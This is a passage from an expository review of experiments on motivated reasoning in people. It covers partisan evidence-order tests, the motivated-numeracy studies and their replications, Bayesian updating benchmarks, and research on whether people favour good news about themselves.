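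Good news about the world had no measurable effect, and the interval includes only small effects. The news had no measurable effect on either people with optimistic first guesses or people with pessimistic ones, so opposite effects in the two groups were not cancelling out. In a separate survey, most respondents expected the good news to make people happier, but they did not expect it to bias people's judgement.

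This fits poorly with Byrnes's suggestion that people drift towards whatever is pleasant to think. It fits better with Mayraz's account, in which optimists overrate the chance of what would benefit themselves, because few participants had anything at stake in the survival of children they would never meet. The parent of a child with leukaemia might well answer differently. But a purely financial stake may not be enough to distort beliefs. *Motivated Political Reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,500 Americans in which moral values affected factual beliefs, in a way that depended on participants' politics. Participants who stood to gain financially from distorting their beliefs did not distort them.

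### The same information in a different order

Studying how people respond to real political information requires a different method. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) compared how much people changed their minds when they read a claim as a fact and when they read it as a hypothesis. According to Little and Nunnari's summary, people changed their minds less in response to the fact, particularly when it was unwelcome. Lilley and Wheaton argue that people have less incentive to resist a hypothesis. But distrust could produce the same difference, because a reader can doubt a stated fact but has to accept a hypothesis for the sake of argument.

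Little and Nunnari rely instead on the fact that Bayes's rule gives the same final odds whatever order the information comes in, even when one piece of information changes the meaning of another. Suppose a voter thinks a ballot proposition is as likely to be good as bad, and reads a favourable verdict from a reviewer who is equally likely to be infallible or just guessing. Her confidence that the proposition is good rises to 75%. It then rises to 100% if she learns that the reviewer is infallible, or returns to 50% if she learns that he was guessing. She would have reached the same figure if she had known about the reviewer first.

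A biased reader's final belief can depend on the order in which she sees the evidence. Suppose she starts at 50%, her party's endorsement of a proposition has a likelihood ratio of 2, and an argument against the proposition has a ratio of 1/2. If she reads the argument before she learns of the endorsement, she takes in both and stays at 50%. If she learns of the endorsement first, she may skim the argument and dismiss it, which leaves her at 67%.

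This assumes that she does not go back and dismiss the argument once she finds out where her party stands. Little and Nunnari think that people rarely do, since it takes effort to reconsider everything one has read. They also acknowledge that the test cannot detect a wish that affected only a person's prior, and they doubt that any design could.

For their first study, they recruited 1,500 Americans online, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Participants considered six real state ballot propositions, including a Colorado plan for ranked-choice voting and a Texas amendment to abolish the office of treasurer in Galveston County. Each proposition had supporters and opponents among politicians in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully name two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents, or the reverse. Participants first said how likely they would be to vote for the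 proposition, then read the endorsements and a short argument for or against it, in random order, and answered again.

Participants' support for a proposition was about 12 points higher when their own party supported it and the other party opposed it than when the positions were reversed. This effect was 0.8 points smaller when participants saw the endorsements before the argument (95% interval from 2.6 points smaller to 1.0 points larger), whereas biased reading would make it larger. Little and Nunnari also found no effect of this order when they analyzed Democrats, Republicans and strong partisans separately. Participants did not remember an argument better when they knew in advance that it agreed with their party.

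People who knew while reading that an argument went against their party rated it about 5 points less persuasive, on a 100-point scale, than people who did not yet know. But the two groups' final support did not clearly differ. Ditto and colleagues' meta-analysis relies on similar ratings, and this result suggests that such ratings can shift without biasing people's conclusions.

### Arguing for an assigned side

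In their second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned another 1,500 people to write an argument for or against each of three ballot propositions, without telling them which party supported each proposition. Some participants learned their side before reading four short pieces of information, and others learned it afterwards. Participants could earn a bonus if the research team found their argument more persuasive than another participant's.

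Among people who learned their side after reading, those who argued for a proposition were 7.1 points more likely to vote for it than those who argued against it, with a 95% interval of about 5.4 to 8.9. Among people who knew their side from the start, the gap was 11.8 points. The two gaps differ by 4.7 points, with an interval of about 2.2 to 7.2. These estimates adjust for each person's starting opinion, because the groups happened to differ slightly before anyone learned their side.

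Participants also estimated how many others would support the proposition, and could earn money for being right. Their estimates showed the same pattern at about half the size, so they were probably not just giving answers that matched what they had written.

Participants reported their support after every piece of information, so Little and Nunnari could see when the two sides separated. Between the first piece and the fourth, people who knew they would argue in favour moved about 2 points towards the proposition relative to people who knew they would argue against it. This shift accounts for about half of the order effect. People were also more likely to use a point that helped their side if they already knew their side when they read it. The researchers had not planned either analysis in detail, and their planned test of memory found no clear difference, so they know less about how the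 bias arises than about its size.

Earlier experiments with assigned sides support the main result. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and colleagues had people bargain over a legal dispute. People who knew their side before they read about the case made more one-sided judgements than people who found out afterwards. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) ran field experiments at two international debating competitions and found that debaters' beliefs moved towards whichever side they had drawn. Little and Nunnari note that effects in this literature are often large, but they also cite a study in which people chose what to consume instead of arguing, and a similar change of order made no such difference.

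A debater's side gives her no evidence about which side is right, so its influence must come from something else. Williams uses experiments of this kind to support his view of partisans as advocates. But the results do not show that the debaters wanted to believe what they argued. Someone who has to write an argument will sensibly look for material that supports it. She may later forget that she looked only for supporting material, and judge the question by the points she remembers. The same explanation fits Kunda's example of the extravert's job.

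Yunhao Zhang and David Rand found some support for this explanation in *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025). In Little and Nunnari's account of the paper, giving people an incentive to pay attention to information affected their beliefs in a similar way to putting them on one side of an argument. A person's desire to win would then affect what she notices, and her beliefs would be biased through an ordinary failure to correct for a one-sided sample. The bias would come from her desire to win, not from a desire for the conclusion to be true.

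### Why a party label had no such effect

Thaler's participants favoured their party, but Little and Nunnari's did not read arguments differently once they knew their party's position. The choice of topics may partly explain the difference. Crime, guns and refugees have divided Americans for years, and people who follow politics usually know which answer helps their side. A Democrat who learns that two Colorado Democrats like ranked-choice voting may not care whether they are right. Little and Nunnari needed unfamiliar propositions because, on an issue like abortion, they would have struggled to find supporters in both parties, and participants would have paid less attention to the endorsements. Little and Nunnari concede that partisan motives might matter more on issues like abortion.

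The experiments also measure different things. In Thaler's, participants either want or don't want to believe the message itself, so any pull towards it appears in their ratings. Little and Nunnari test whether an endorsement changes how people treat other information. Their test would miss a motive factor that multiplies the odds by the same amount at any point, because the result would be the same in either order. If participants backed their party's position partly because they wanted to agree with it, the 12-point effect of the endorsement would include both that wish and any sensible trust in the party's judgement, without separating them.

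Some people seem to favour their own side in this way. Kevin Bauer and colleagues (2023) found that participants gave 33% more weight to guesses from their own group than to guesses from another group. The researchers attribute this to "source utility", which suggests that participants liked relying on their own group and did not just think it was better informed.

The order test was also not very sensitive, because the arguments had little effect. A favourable argument left participants only about 4 points more supportive than an unfavourable one. If everyone who already knew the endorsements had ignored any argument that went against their party, about half of the arguments would have had no effect, and the endorsement's effect would have been about 2 points larger when it came first. The data are consistent with an increase of up to 1 point. This rules out the possibility that participants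 dismissed every unwelcome argument, but they could still have dismissed a third of them.

Participants who had to argue read four pieces of information instead of one, and support was about 10 points higher when all four were favourable than when none was. By the same reasoning, ignoring all unwelcome information could have produced an order effect of about 5 points. The second study therefore left more than twice as much room for bias as the first, so some of the difference between their results may come from the amount of reading rather than the arguing.

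Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than generally believed and arises mainly when people argue. They suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters. The experiments support the claim that arguing biases people, but they are weaker evidence that party loyalty does not bias them, given Thaler's results on familiar topics and the small effect of the arguments in the first study.

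### Which motive is it?

Thaler's participants answered alone and for money, and were promised that nobody else would see their individual answers. Their ratings of unwelcome messages therefore could not win them immediate approval from friends. They may still have answered out of a habit learned among friends, or because they wanted to think well of themselves or their party. One of the nine political topics was whether Democrats or Republicans had scored better on the experiment's own questions. A participant might want her party to win because its success reflects well on her, or she might want the win for its own sake.

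Party loyalty cannot explain why people who argued for a proposition came to like it, because nobody told them where the parties stood. But they may have wanted the bonus, wanted to be good at the task, or disliked defending something they did not believe, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Neither Thaler's experiments nor Little and Nunnari's test whether people treat status as evidence. Thaler's sources had no reputation. Little and Nunnari listed the endorsers' jobs but did not compare respected endorsers with obscure ones. A voter could show the full bias Thaler describes and still be right to rely on a well-informed friend about the economy.

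Merola designed an experiment to change the motives directly. More than 2,000 Americans answered a set of questions and returned about a week later. The researchers then told some of them that they had done well or badly, which was meant to raise or lower their self-esteem. They told others that their answers were similar to or different from everyone else's, which was meant to make them feel that they did or did not fit in. Most of this feedback was false, as the researchers told participants at the end.

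The participants then played a game in which they could earn money by learning two facts over ten rounds. One fact, about unemployment under Joe Biden and Donald Trump, was unwelcome to Democrats, and the other, about the deficit under Trump and Obama, was unwelcome to Republicans. In each round they received a clue that was likely but not certain to be right. If people defend their party's view to feel better about themselves, those who had just heard that they did badly should learn the unwelcome fact more slowly. If people defend it to belong, those who had heard that they did not fit in should learn it more slowly. Merola's conference abstract describes these comparisons but does not report the results.

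In *Biased Partisan Processing of Factual Information*, Merola, Lyons and Reifler instead vary the audience, telling respondents that they may have to justify their answers to supporters of their own party or to people with no party.

The feedback on esteem and belonging contains no political information, which improves on earlier attempts, but it may still provide evidence. A person who hears that she did badly on a set of questions has a reason to trust her own opinions less. If she hears that most people gave different answers, she has a reason to think she was wrong, whether or not she minds being different.

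## Testing whether better reasoners are less biased

Another way to tell motivated reasoning from limited reasoning is to compare people who reason well with people who reason badly. If the voter is wrong about the economy because she has little time or little skill with figures, people with more of either should make fewer mistakes. Skilled supporters of the two parties should also disagree less than other supporters do. But if she reasons to keep a belief, skill may help her keep it, because she can find flaws in an unwelcome report that a less skilled reader would miss.

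Surveys seem to favour the second prediction. In the United States, the best educated and most numerate supporters of the two parties disagree most about climate change, fracking and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. But these supporters also tend to know more about what their side believes and why, which could produce the same pattern even if they had no wish to believe it.

Suppose a Democrat and a Republican who follow politics closely each start at 50% on a question, and each reads five independent reports in their usual newspaper. Each report favours that newspaper's side with a likelihood ratio of 2. The Democrat ends up at 97% and the Republican at 3%. A less attentive Democrat and Republican, who also start at 50%, read only one such report each and end up at 67% and 33%. The attentive pair are much further apart, though all four followed Bayes's rule. Researchers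 have therefore tried giving able and less able people the same new information.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Dawson and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. In spring 2013 they asked 1,111 American adults to read a small table of results from an invented study. Some read about a cream for skin rashes and others about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The example of the gun version here comes from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, with percentages added in the last column.

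| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share where crime increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that two quick comparisons gave the wrong answer. Crime increased in a smaller share of the cities with gun control than of the cities without it. Gun control could still look harmful at a glance, because crime increased in most of the cities that had it. Crime also increased in 223 cities with gun control and only 107 without it, but there were more than twice as many cities with gun control. The researchers then swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

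The participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. On average they got 3.7 questions right, and 59% of them misread the table. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% gave the correct answer in the skin cream version, where party made no real difference, compared with 57% in the gun version.

Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who would welcome the correct answer about guns with people who would not. Among people who got seven questions right on the numeracy test, those who would welcome the correct answer about guns were 45 percentage points more likely to find it. Among people who got three right, the gap was 25 points. Higher numeracy therefore seemed to widen the gap by 20 points, but the margin of error was 16 points, so the true figure could be as low as 4.

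The gap widened because numeracy helped mainly when the quick answer was unwelcome. When the table showed that the ban reduced crime, highly numerate liberal Democrats were 32 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to read it correctly. When it showed that the ban increased crime, their advantage was 11 points, which could be due to chance. For conservative Republicans, the advantage was 21 points when they would welcome the correct answer and 3 when they would not.

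Kahan and colleagues conclude that people stop thinking when the quick answer pleases them and look again when it doesn't, and that only numerate people gain much by looking again. They add that participants can't just have been stating their party's view, since the less numerate could have done that equally well. The experiment also avoids the problem of trust, because a participant who thinks the study they were given is a fraud can still work out what its table shows.

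This test does not avoid the problem of priors. Suppose a reader has good reasons to think that gun bans reduce crime, and at first glance the table seems to show the opposite. She may well suspect that she has misread it. Checking takes effort, and a resource-rational reader would check where a mistake seems most likely. If the first glance confirms what she expected, she moves on. A numerate reader who checks will usually find the right answer, and an innumerate one often won't, so the gap between readers with opposing expectations would grow with numeracy even if nobody wanted a particular answer.

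Unexpectedly, participants did better when the table showed that the ban increased crime, whatever their politics. The difference was about 26 points for a person of average views and numeracy. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people on both sides expected the ban to fail. If so, an expectation that had little to do with party affected how well people read the table. The effect was about as large as the partisan gap among the less numerate.

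Kahan and colleagues also argue that their result counts against treating political bias as bounded rationality. If disagreeing with friends harms a citizen more than being wrong about guns, it makes sense for the best reasoners to use their skill to reach the views their friends hold. This explains why numerate people might be more biased, but the argument depends on the extra bias being real.

### Repeating the experiment

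In 2017, Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate the effect. A guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website questioned whether their study was a convincing replication, since they were testing a method for reducing bias. Kahan and a co-author also argued that failures like this might come from small samples of people who were easy to recruit and did not represent typical Americans.

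Persson and colleagues then tried to replicate the effect in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), after committing to an analysis plan. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, a later paper with Persson among its authors, reports that the replication found no evidence that numeracy makes motivated reasoning worse. But Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand class its results as mixed in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). They count one independent team that had replicated the effect, in Australia, six that had failed to, and three that had found mixed results.

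To answer the complaint about samples, Stagnaro and colleagues used AmeriSpeak, a panel drawn at random from the whole American population. One of the original researchers agreed beforehand that it was representative enough. In January 2022, each of 2,355 people read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. The numbers in the tables were the same as in 2013.

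Participants were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numerate people read it better, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the gap between readings of welcome and unwelcome answers was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, the reverse of the original pattern. Only the tax table produced a pattern like the original one. The gun control and tax patterns could both be due to chance.

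This is much better evidence than the original experiment, with twice as many people and five topics instead of one. It counts against the claim that numeracy enlarges bias. It also counts against the simplest version of the opposing theory, that people favour their own side only because they are poor with numbers. If that were so, the gap should have closed among the most numerate, and across the five topics it did not.

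Stagnaro and colleagues also checked whether prior beliefs could explain the gap. People read the table about 6 points better when it agreed with what they already believed about the topic, but controlling for this reduced the effect of politics only from 9.3 points to 8.1. So either a motive accounts for most of the gap, or the measure of belief missed some of what people expected the table to show.

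The British study *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, 2024) separates bias from inaccuracy more clearly. Participants first said whether governments should impose stricter rules on carbon emissions. Days later, they read two invented studies, one in which such rules reduced emissions and one in which they increased them. A reader could err in favour of the rules, by concluding that both studies show they work, or err equally far against them, by concluding that both show they backfire.

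In samples of 556 and 1,198 people, participants' mistakes tended to fit their earlier opinions. Numerate people made smaller mistakes overall, but the link between opinion and the direction of the mistake was no weaker or stronger among them. The same was true of people who enjoy thinking hard, so being willing to make an effort did not remove the bias either.

### "Lazy, not biased"

In a 2019 paper whose title begins "Lazy, not biased", Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that people fall for partisan fake news mainly because they do not think enough. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who did well on the test were also better at judging whether political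 headlines were true.

If reasoning mostly served a motive, good reasoners should not have had this advantage. But people who do well on such puzzles may also read more news and remember more of it, so the result does not prove that thinking harder about a headline would have helped the others. The experiments on paying for accuracy are better evidence for that, because the researchers randomly chose whom to offer payment.

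Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres extended the argument to science in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*. They objected that researchers had drawn broad conclusions from a few unusual issues, such as climate change and evolution. So they asked Americans about 17 scientific claims that people in a pilot survey had expected to divide the parties, but most of the claims hardly did. Good reasoners were generally more likely to accept the scientific position whatever their politics, and basic scientific knowledge predicted people's beliefs more consistently than anything else they measured.

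Pennycook and colleagues removed 312 of the 1,003 people in their first sample for failing attention checks. Nearly half of the 1,018 people in the second sample failed, and the researchers departed from their plan and kept everyone. They report that the main correlations were very similar with and without the inattentive people.

A bigger difficulty is that Kahan's theory does not predict polarisation on most scientific topics, because Kahan and colleagues hold that very few facts become symbols of group loyalty. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example, and on such questions Kahan also expects good reasoners to be more accurate. A list of topics on which the parties largely agree therefore shows that identity protection is rare, which both sides accept, but not what happens on the few topics where they disagree.

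Pennycook and colleagues ran two further experiments on climate change, which divides the parties, and asked participants to evaluate arguments in a partisan way. Under these instructions, good reasoners were, if anything, less polarised than others. This counts against Kahan's account, though people told to be partisan may not reason like people who fear losing their friends.

### Comparing people with Bayes's rule

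Most studies in this debate ask people to rate or interpret evidence. In a 2013 study by Kahan, participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test and were then told either that people who accept climate change score higher on it or that people who doubt climate change do. Each side rated the test as more valid when told that its own members scored higher, and the two sides disagreed most among participants with the highest scores. But ratings can be misleading. In Kunda's caffeine study, women who drank a lot of coffee criticised the research linking caffeine to disease but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

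Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, therefore measured beliefs directly. They showed 501 Americans 16 statements from fact-checking websites, half favourable to Democrats and half to Republicans. One was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Trump. Participants gave the probability that each statement was true, then saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times in three. After all 16 statements, they gave a probability for each again.

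A signal that is right two times in three has a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone who thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true has odds of 3 to 2, and the signal TRUE should raise these to 3 to 1, or 75%. If she says 80%, her answer is 5 percentage points too high. A biased person would update too much when the signal suited her party and too little when it did not.

People who did better on a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test came closer to the correct figure. The correlation between their scores and their errors was about −0.2, and it was weaker when Tappin and colleagues measured errors as ratios instead of differences. Better reasoners also responded more to welcome signals and less to unwelcome ones than worse reasoners did, which looks like the bias that Kahan predicts.

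Comparing everyone with Bayes's rule changes how the results should be interpreted. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule requires a move of 15 points after either kind of signal. Worse reasoners move 12 points after a welcome signal and 18 after an unwelcome one, while better reasoners move 15 points both times. The better reasoners favour their own side more than the worse reasoners do, but only because the worse reasoners underreact to welcome signals and overreact to unwelcome ones. The actual results looked broadly like this, and without a benchmark Tappin and colleagues could easily have mistaken them for support for Kahan.

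They repeated the study with 1,004 people who had to estimate how accurate the signals were. This time, participants changed their beliefs much less than their own estimates justified. Better reasoners again came closer to the rule, and showed little sign of favouring their own party.

These studies do not rule out motivated reasoning. The benchmark takes a person's reported prior as given, so it cannot detect a wish that shaped the prior. In the second study, it also takes the person's own opinion of the signals as given. Participants got no reminder of their earlier answers or of the signals, so some of the worse reasoners may just have forgotten them. Tappin and colleagues also point out that none of their statements concerned deeply entrenched disputes like gun control.

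Whether better reasoners are less biased may depend mostly on the form of the evidence. Kahan's numerate partisans could restudy a table until they found the answer they wanted. A reader who sees only the word FALSE has no data to reinterpret, so her skill can help her update correctly but does little to help her avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

### A learner with only a few ideas in mind

The studies described above treat skill as a trait that some people have more of. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues instead built models of learners who can keep only a limited number of possibilities in mind, and compared the models with people's answers (*Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, 2025).

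They adapted the task that Alan Jern and colleagues had used to show that Bayes's rule can make people's beliefs diverge. A patient has one of four diseases. A1 and A2 are variants of one type, and H1 and H2 are variants of another. A test names the right disease 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. The doctor runs it twice and gets A1, then H1. The table shows the calculation with round figures close to those in the experiment.

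| Disease | Patients per 1,000 who have it | Chance of getting A1 and then H1 | Patients expected to get these results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50 | 7% | 3.5 |
| A2 | 300 | 1% | 3 |
| H1 | 400 | 7% | 28 |
| H2 | 250 | 1% | 2.5 |

The test results lower the chance of a type A disease from 35% to 18% (6.5 out of 37), because H1 is common and explains the results well. A learner from a place where the figures for the two types are reversed should move from 65% to 82%. Both learners have seen the same contradictory results, and both should become more confident in what they already thought.

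An ideal learner considers all the possibilities at once, but the model learners of Gelpí and colleagues work with 2, 10 or 100 guesses.

1. The learner begins with a set of guesses about the disease, mostly common ones.
2. When the results arrive, it gives each guess more or less weight depending on how well that guess explains them.
3. If a few guesses now carry most of the weight, it drops weak guesses and makes copies of strong ones.
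4. It then considers replacing its guesses with new ones, either once or ten times over, and tends to accept a replacement that fits better.

A motive enters at the last step, making the learner think too often of the diseases it prefers. The learner still judges those diseases by the evidence. This resembles the one-sided memory search in Kunda's account.

Learners with 100 guesses came close to Bayes's rule. Those with two guesses strayed furthest from it, because a learner with so few guesses may never think of the disease that best explains the results. On average, they changed their minds too little. Whether the evidence called for them to move apart or come together, they did so less than they should have. Limited thinking can therefore make people less polarised, which complicates the prediction that poor reasoners should disagree more.

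In the first study, 314 Americans did the medical task. When the evidence should have made people more certain, 45% became more certain, compared with 31% of a control group whose results should have changed nothing. When it should have made them less certain, 53% became less certain, compared with 28% of the control group. These differences were in the expected direction, but the average increase in certainty was too small to distinguish from zero. The model of a learner with two guesses fit people's answers best. The answers were about nine times as probable under that model as under Bayes's rule, and about four times as probable as under the models with ten guesses.

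In the second study, Gelpí and colleagues tested the effect of a motive. They told 1,206 people about a problem in their home state, such as an acidic lake, that human activity or natural geology might have caused. Half of them also read that dealing with one of the causes would raise their taxes by 5%. The tax had no clear effect on how people changed their minds after seeing the test results. The model of a learner with two guesses and no motive again fitted best, and people's answers were more than 200 times as probable under it as under any model with a motive.

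That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the tax gave people no wish strong enough to matter, a model that leaves out wishes was bound to do better. The tax was imaginary, and participants received 70 cents for taking part. Their friends weren't watching, and neither answer affected anyone's standing. Barron, Becker and Huck had already found that moral values distorted beliefs in their experiment but real financial stakes did not, so a tax is a poor substitute for loyalty to a group.

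Participants read about the tax before giving their first estimate, so a motive may also have affected their opinions before they saw the test results. Those who thought the issue affected them more tended to start out more certain if they faced a tax, though this result was borderline, and less certain if they faced no tax. Gelpí and colleagues did not expect this pattern and call it preliminary.

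After the test results, the people facing a tax who felt most affected moved towards the cause that would cost them money, which does not look like ordinary wishful thinking. Perhaps they were worried, or caring about the issue made them draw on their existing beliefs. Liberals and moderates thought human activity was the more likely cause of acidity, whatever the researchers told them about how common each cause was. The study is therefore good evidence that people consider few possibilities at a time, but weak evidence that group loyalty does not affect which ones they consider.

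### Mistakes that people welcome

Gelpí and colleagues treat a shortage of ideas as a fixed limit on the learner, but some limits may apply only when it suits the person. In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2024) studied people who could use confusion as an excuse for selfish behaviour. For example, someone might have to choose between keeping some money and giving a charity a sum that comes in several parts. If she adds up the parts incorrectly and gets too low a total, keeping the money looks more reasonable.

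According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Motivated Errors* (2022), 5,432 people took part in the experiments. They made mistakes related to addition when these helped justify selfishness, and the mistakes disappeared when the researchers removed the selfish motive, so the participants could do the sums. A researcher who saw only the mistakes might have concluded that the participants were bad at arithmetic or had not tried.

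In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024) reran the original analysis and got exactly the same results. But some data on individual participants were missing, so they could not fully check whether other reasonable analyses would give the same results. It is also unclear what the participants believed. Exley and Kessler describe their results as consistent with people acting confused. A person can act confused while knowing what the total is, in which case she has found an excuse for what she did without coming to believe anything false.

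The experiments still weaken a common argument for bounded rationality, that a mistake must be unmotivated if it is simple and people often make it. A better test is whether people make the same mistake when they have nothing to gain from it. Kahan's experiment tested this with the skin cream table. Many people misread it too, which suggests that much of the difficulty was genuine and that only the difference between the parties' answers about guns needed another explanation.

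Exley and Kessler also studied correlation neglect, the voter's mistake of counting two friends who repeat one broadcast as two independent witnesses. In the experiments, selfish motives increased the error when it excused a selfish choice and reduced it when the correct answer did. The voter may likewise count the broadcast twice when it reports bad news about the other party's record, but notice that her friends share a source when the news about that party is good.

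## Testing whether people protect their self-image

People may bend their reasoning to think well of themselves, even on questions unrelated to their political party or friends. Most people do think well of themselves. In a 1981 survey by Ola Svenson, 88% of the American drivers considered themselves safer than the median driver. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) combined 291 samples, totaling more than 950,000 participants, and found that people reliably rate themselves above average, more so for personality traits than for abilities.

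Benoît and Dubra (2008) argue in *Overconfidence?* that a majority of people can rate themselves above the median without anyone making a mistake. If they are right, Svenson's result doesn't show that many of his drivers were fooling themselves, even though only half of all drivers can be in the top half.

### An easy test that most people pass

Suppose 100 people take an easy test of some skill. Fifty are strong and fifty are weak, and nobody knows beforehand which they are. All the strong people and 30 of the weak ones pass. Anyone who passes can work out that 50 of the 80 who passed are strong, so she has a 62.5% chance of being in the top half. Eighty percent of the group now think they are probably above the median, and all of them have reasoned correctly.

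A hard test has the opposite effect. If 20 of the strong people pass and everyone else fails, each of the 80 who failed has a 37.5% chance (30 in 80) of being strong, so most of the group now think they are probably below the median. This matches research findings that people rate themselves above average mainly at easy tasks and sometimes rate themselves below average at difficult ones. Driving resembles the easy test if most drivers have avoided a serious accident.

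If everyone in a group understands the test and follows Bayes's rule, their estimates of their own chance of being in the top half must average 50%. In the easy test they do, because 80 people give themselves a 62.5% chance and 20 know they are in the bottom half. Similarly, if seven people out of ten each think they have at least an even chance of finishing in the top three, their beliefs can't all be rational, because together they expect to fill at least 3.5 places and there are only three. Svenson found that 82.5% of American drivers put themselves in the top 30%. If each meant they had at least an even chance of being there, their beliefs imply that at least 41% of drivers are in the top 30%. But Svenson did not ask how sure they were.

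Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, tested for overconfidence by having people bet for money. In their first experiment, 129 people chose whether to try to win $10 by scoring in the top half on an easy quiz or by drawing a winning poker chip from a bag. When the chip had a 50% chance of winning, 74% bet on themselves. When that chance rose to 60%, only 64% did, although up to 83% could have done so rationally. The researchers had concluded from such bets in 2008, in *A Proper Test of Overconfidence*, that they had no evidence of overconfidence.

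They changed their minds after comparing the bets with the scores. About half of the participants had chosen to bet on finishing in the top 30% rather than take an even chance of the prize. At least half of those who bet on themselves should have finished in the top 30%, but only a third did. In a second experiment, 74 students stated their chance of finishing in the top half. The average was 67%, when it should have been no more than about 52%, allowing for rounding.

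People overrate themselves, at least on easy quizzes, but this could be an honest mistake. Students who got all five questions right on a practice quiz gave themselves, on average, a 71% chance of finishing in the top half, and 71% of them did. Those who got three or four right were almost as confident, but only about 40% of them did. They may not have realised how easy everyone else would find the questions.

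Benoît and colleagues also tried to strengthen the wish to do well. In the first experiment, they told some participants that the quiz measured intelligence, and that intelligent people earn more and live longer. They told the others only that it contained maths and logic puzzles. The first group was no more likely to bet on itself, and it scored worse, averaging 16.6 correct answers out of 20 compared with 18 for the second group. This counts somewhat against a motive to protect self-image, although people who had signed up for a study called "Test yourself" may already have cared about their scores.

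### Good and bad news about intelligence

Researchers can learn more by watching how people's opinions of themselves change. Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, gave 656 undergraduates an IQ test and asked them to estimate the probability that they had scored in the top half. Each student then received four messages saying that she was in the top or bottom half, and gave a new estimate after each one. The students knew that each message had a 75% chance of being correct.

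A message that is right three times in four has a likelihood ratio of 3 if it is good news and 1/3 if it is bad news. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes's rule into addition:

log of final odds = log of first odds + (good messages − bad messages) × log 3

Good and bad news should therefore move a student's log odds equally far in opposite directions, whatever she believed at the start. If she starts at 50%, one good message should take her to 75% and one bad message to 25%. Two good and two bad messages should leave her where she began.

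On average, the students changed their beliefs only 35% as much as Bayes's rule requires. They also changed them about 15% more after good news than after bad. At these rates, a student who began at 50% would rise to about 60% after a good message and fall to just under 42% after a bad one. The preference for good news is therefore small compared with the general reluctance to change beliefs. Its effect still accumulated over several messages, so students who received two good and two bad messages ended up significantly more confident, even though the messages cancelled out.

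People also make mistakes with probabilities when their self-image is not involved, so Mobius and colleagues had participants estimate a robot's performance instead of their own, with the same kind of messages. Their estimates followed Bayes's rule much more closely. In the main experiment, students who did well on the IQ test were just as biased as those who did badly, which would be surprising if the bias came from weak reasoning.

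Mobius and colleagues model why a person who wants to feel clever would discount good news about her ability as well as bad news. In their model, she enjoys believing in her ability but will later have to decide whether to act on that belief. Giving extra weight to good news makes her happier on average, but a lucky run of it could tempt her into a venture that she is not good enough for. Responding less to all news keeps her confidence steady and protects her from this. The model accounts for both the extra weight on good news and the weak response to news overall, although people who merely find probabilities difficult would also respond too little.

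The comparison with the robot is the most persuasive part of this study. Its one weakness is that a student knows things about her own test that she does not know about a robot's. She may remember a question she is sure she got right and think about it again after each message. She should have allowed for that question in her first estimate, but failing to do so would be a mistake, not necessarily wishful thinking.

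David Eil and Justin Rao found a somewhat different bias in *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), which tested beliefs about intelligence and beauty. Their participants followed Bayes's rule fairly closely after good news. After bad news, they gave little weight to how strong the news was, their answers were much harder to predict, and they became less willing to learn more. The students in Mobius and colleagues' study responded too little to good news as well. Both studies suggest people treat unwelcome news about themselves differently, but they measure different errors.

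### Experiments without the bias

Later experiments have often failed to find a preference for good news. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) cites work by Seda Ertac and others in which people responded equally to good and bad news, responded more to bad news, or did so only in some settings. Thomas Buser, Leonie Gerhards and Joël van der Weele also found no clear bias.

Alexander Coutts compared news about participants' own abilities, news about money they might win, and news that was neither good nor bad for them. In all three cases people responded too little and gave some messages more weight than others, and having something to hope for did not change the pattern. Coutts attributes the unequal weights to the order in which the messages arrived, a form of confirmation bias. If this is right, confident people may favour good news only because it agrees with what they already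 think. The researcher would then be seeing the effect of a prior belief, as in the experiments on the death penalty.

Money alone does not seem to produce the bias either. Kai Barron, in *Belief updating*, gave participants a financial reason to prefer one outcome and found that they followed Bayes's rule closely and did not favour good news. This is consistent with Mobius and colleagues, who expected people to protect their opinion of themselves, not their hopes of a small prize. The result also makes it less likely that people favour all news that benefits them.

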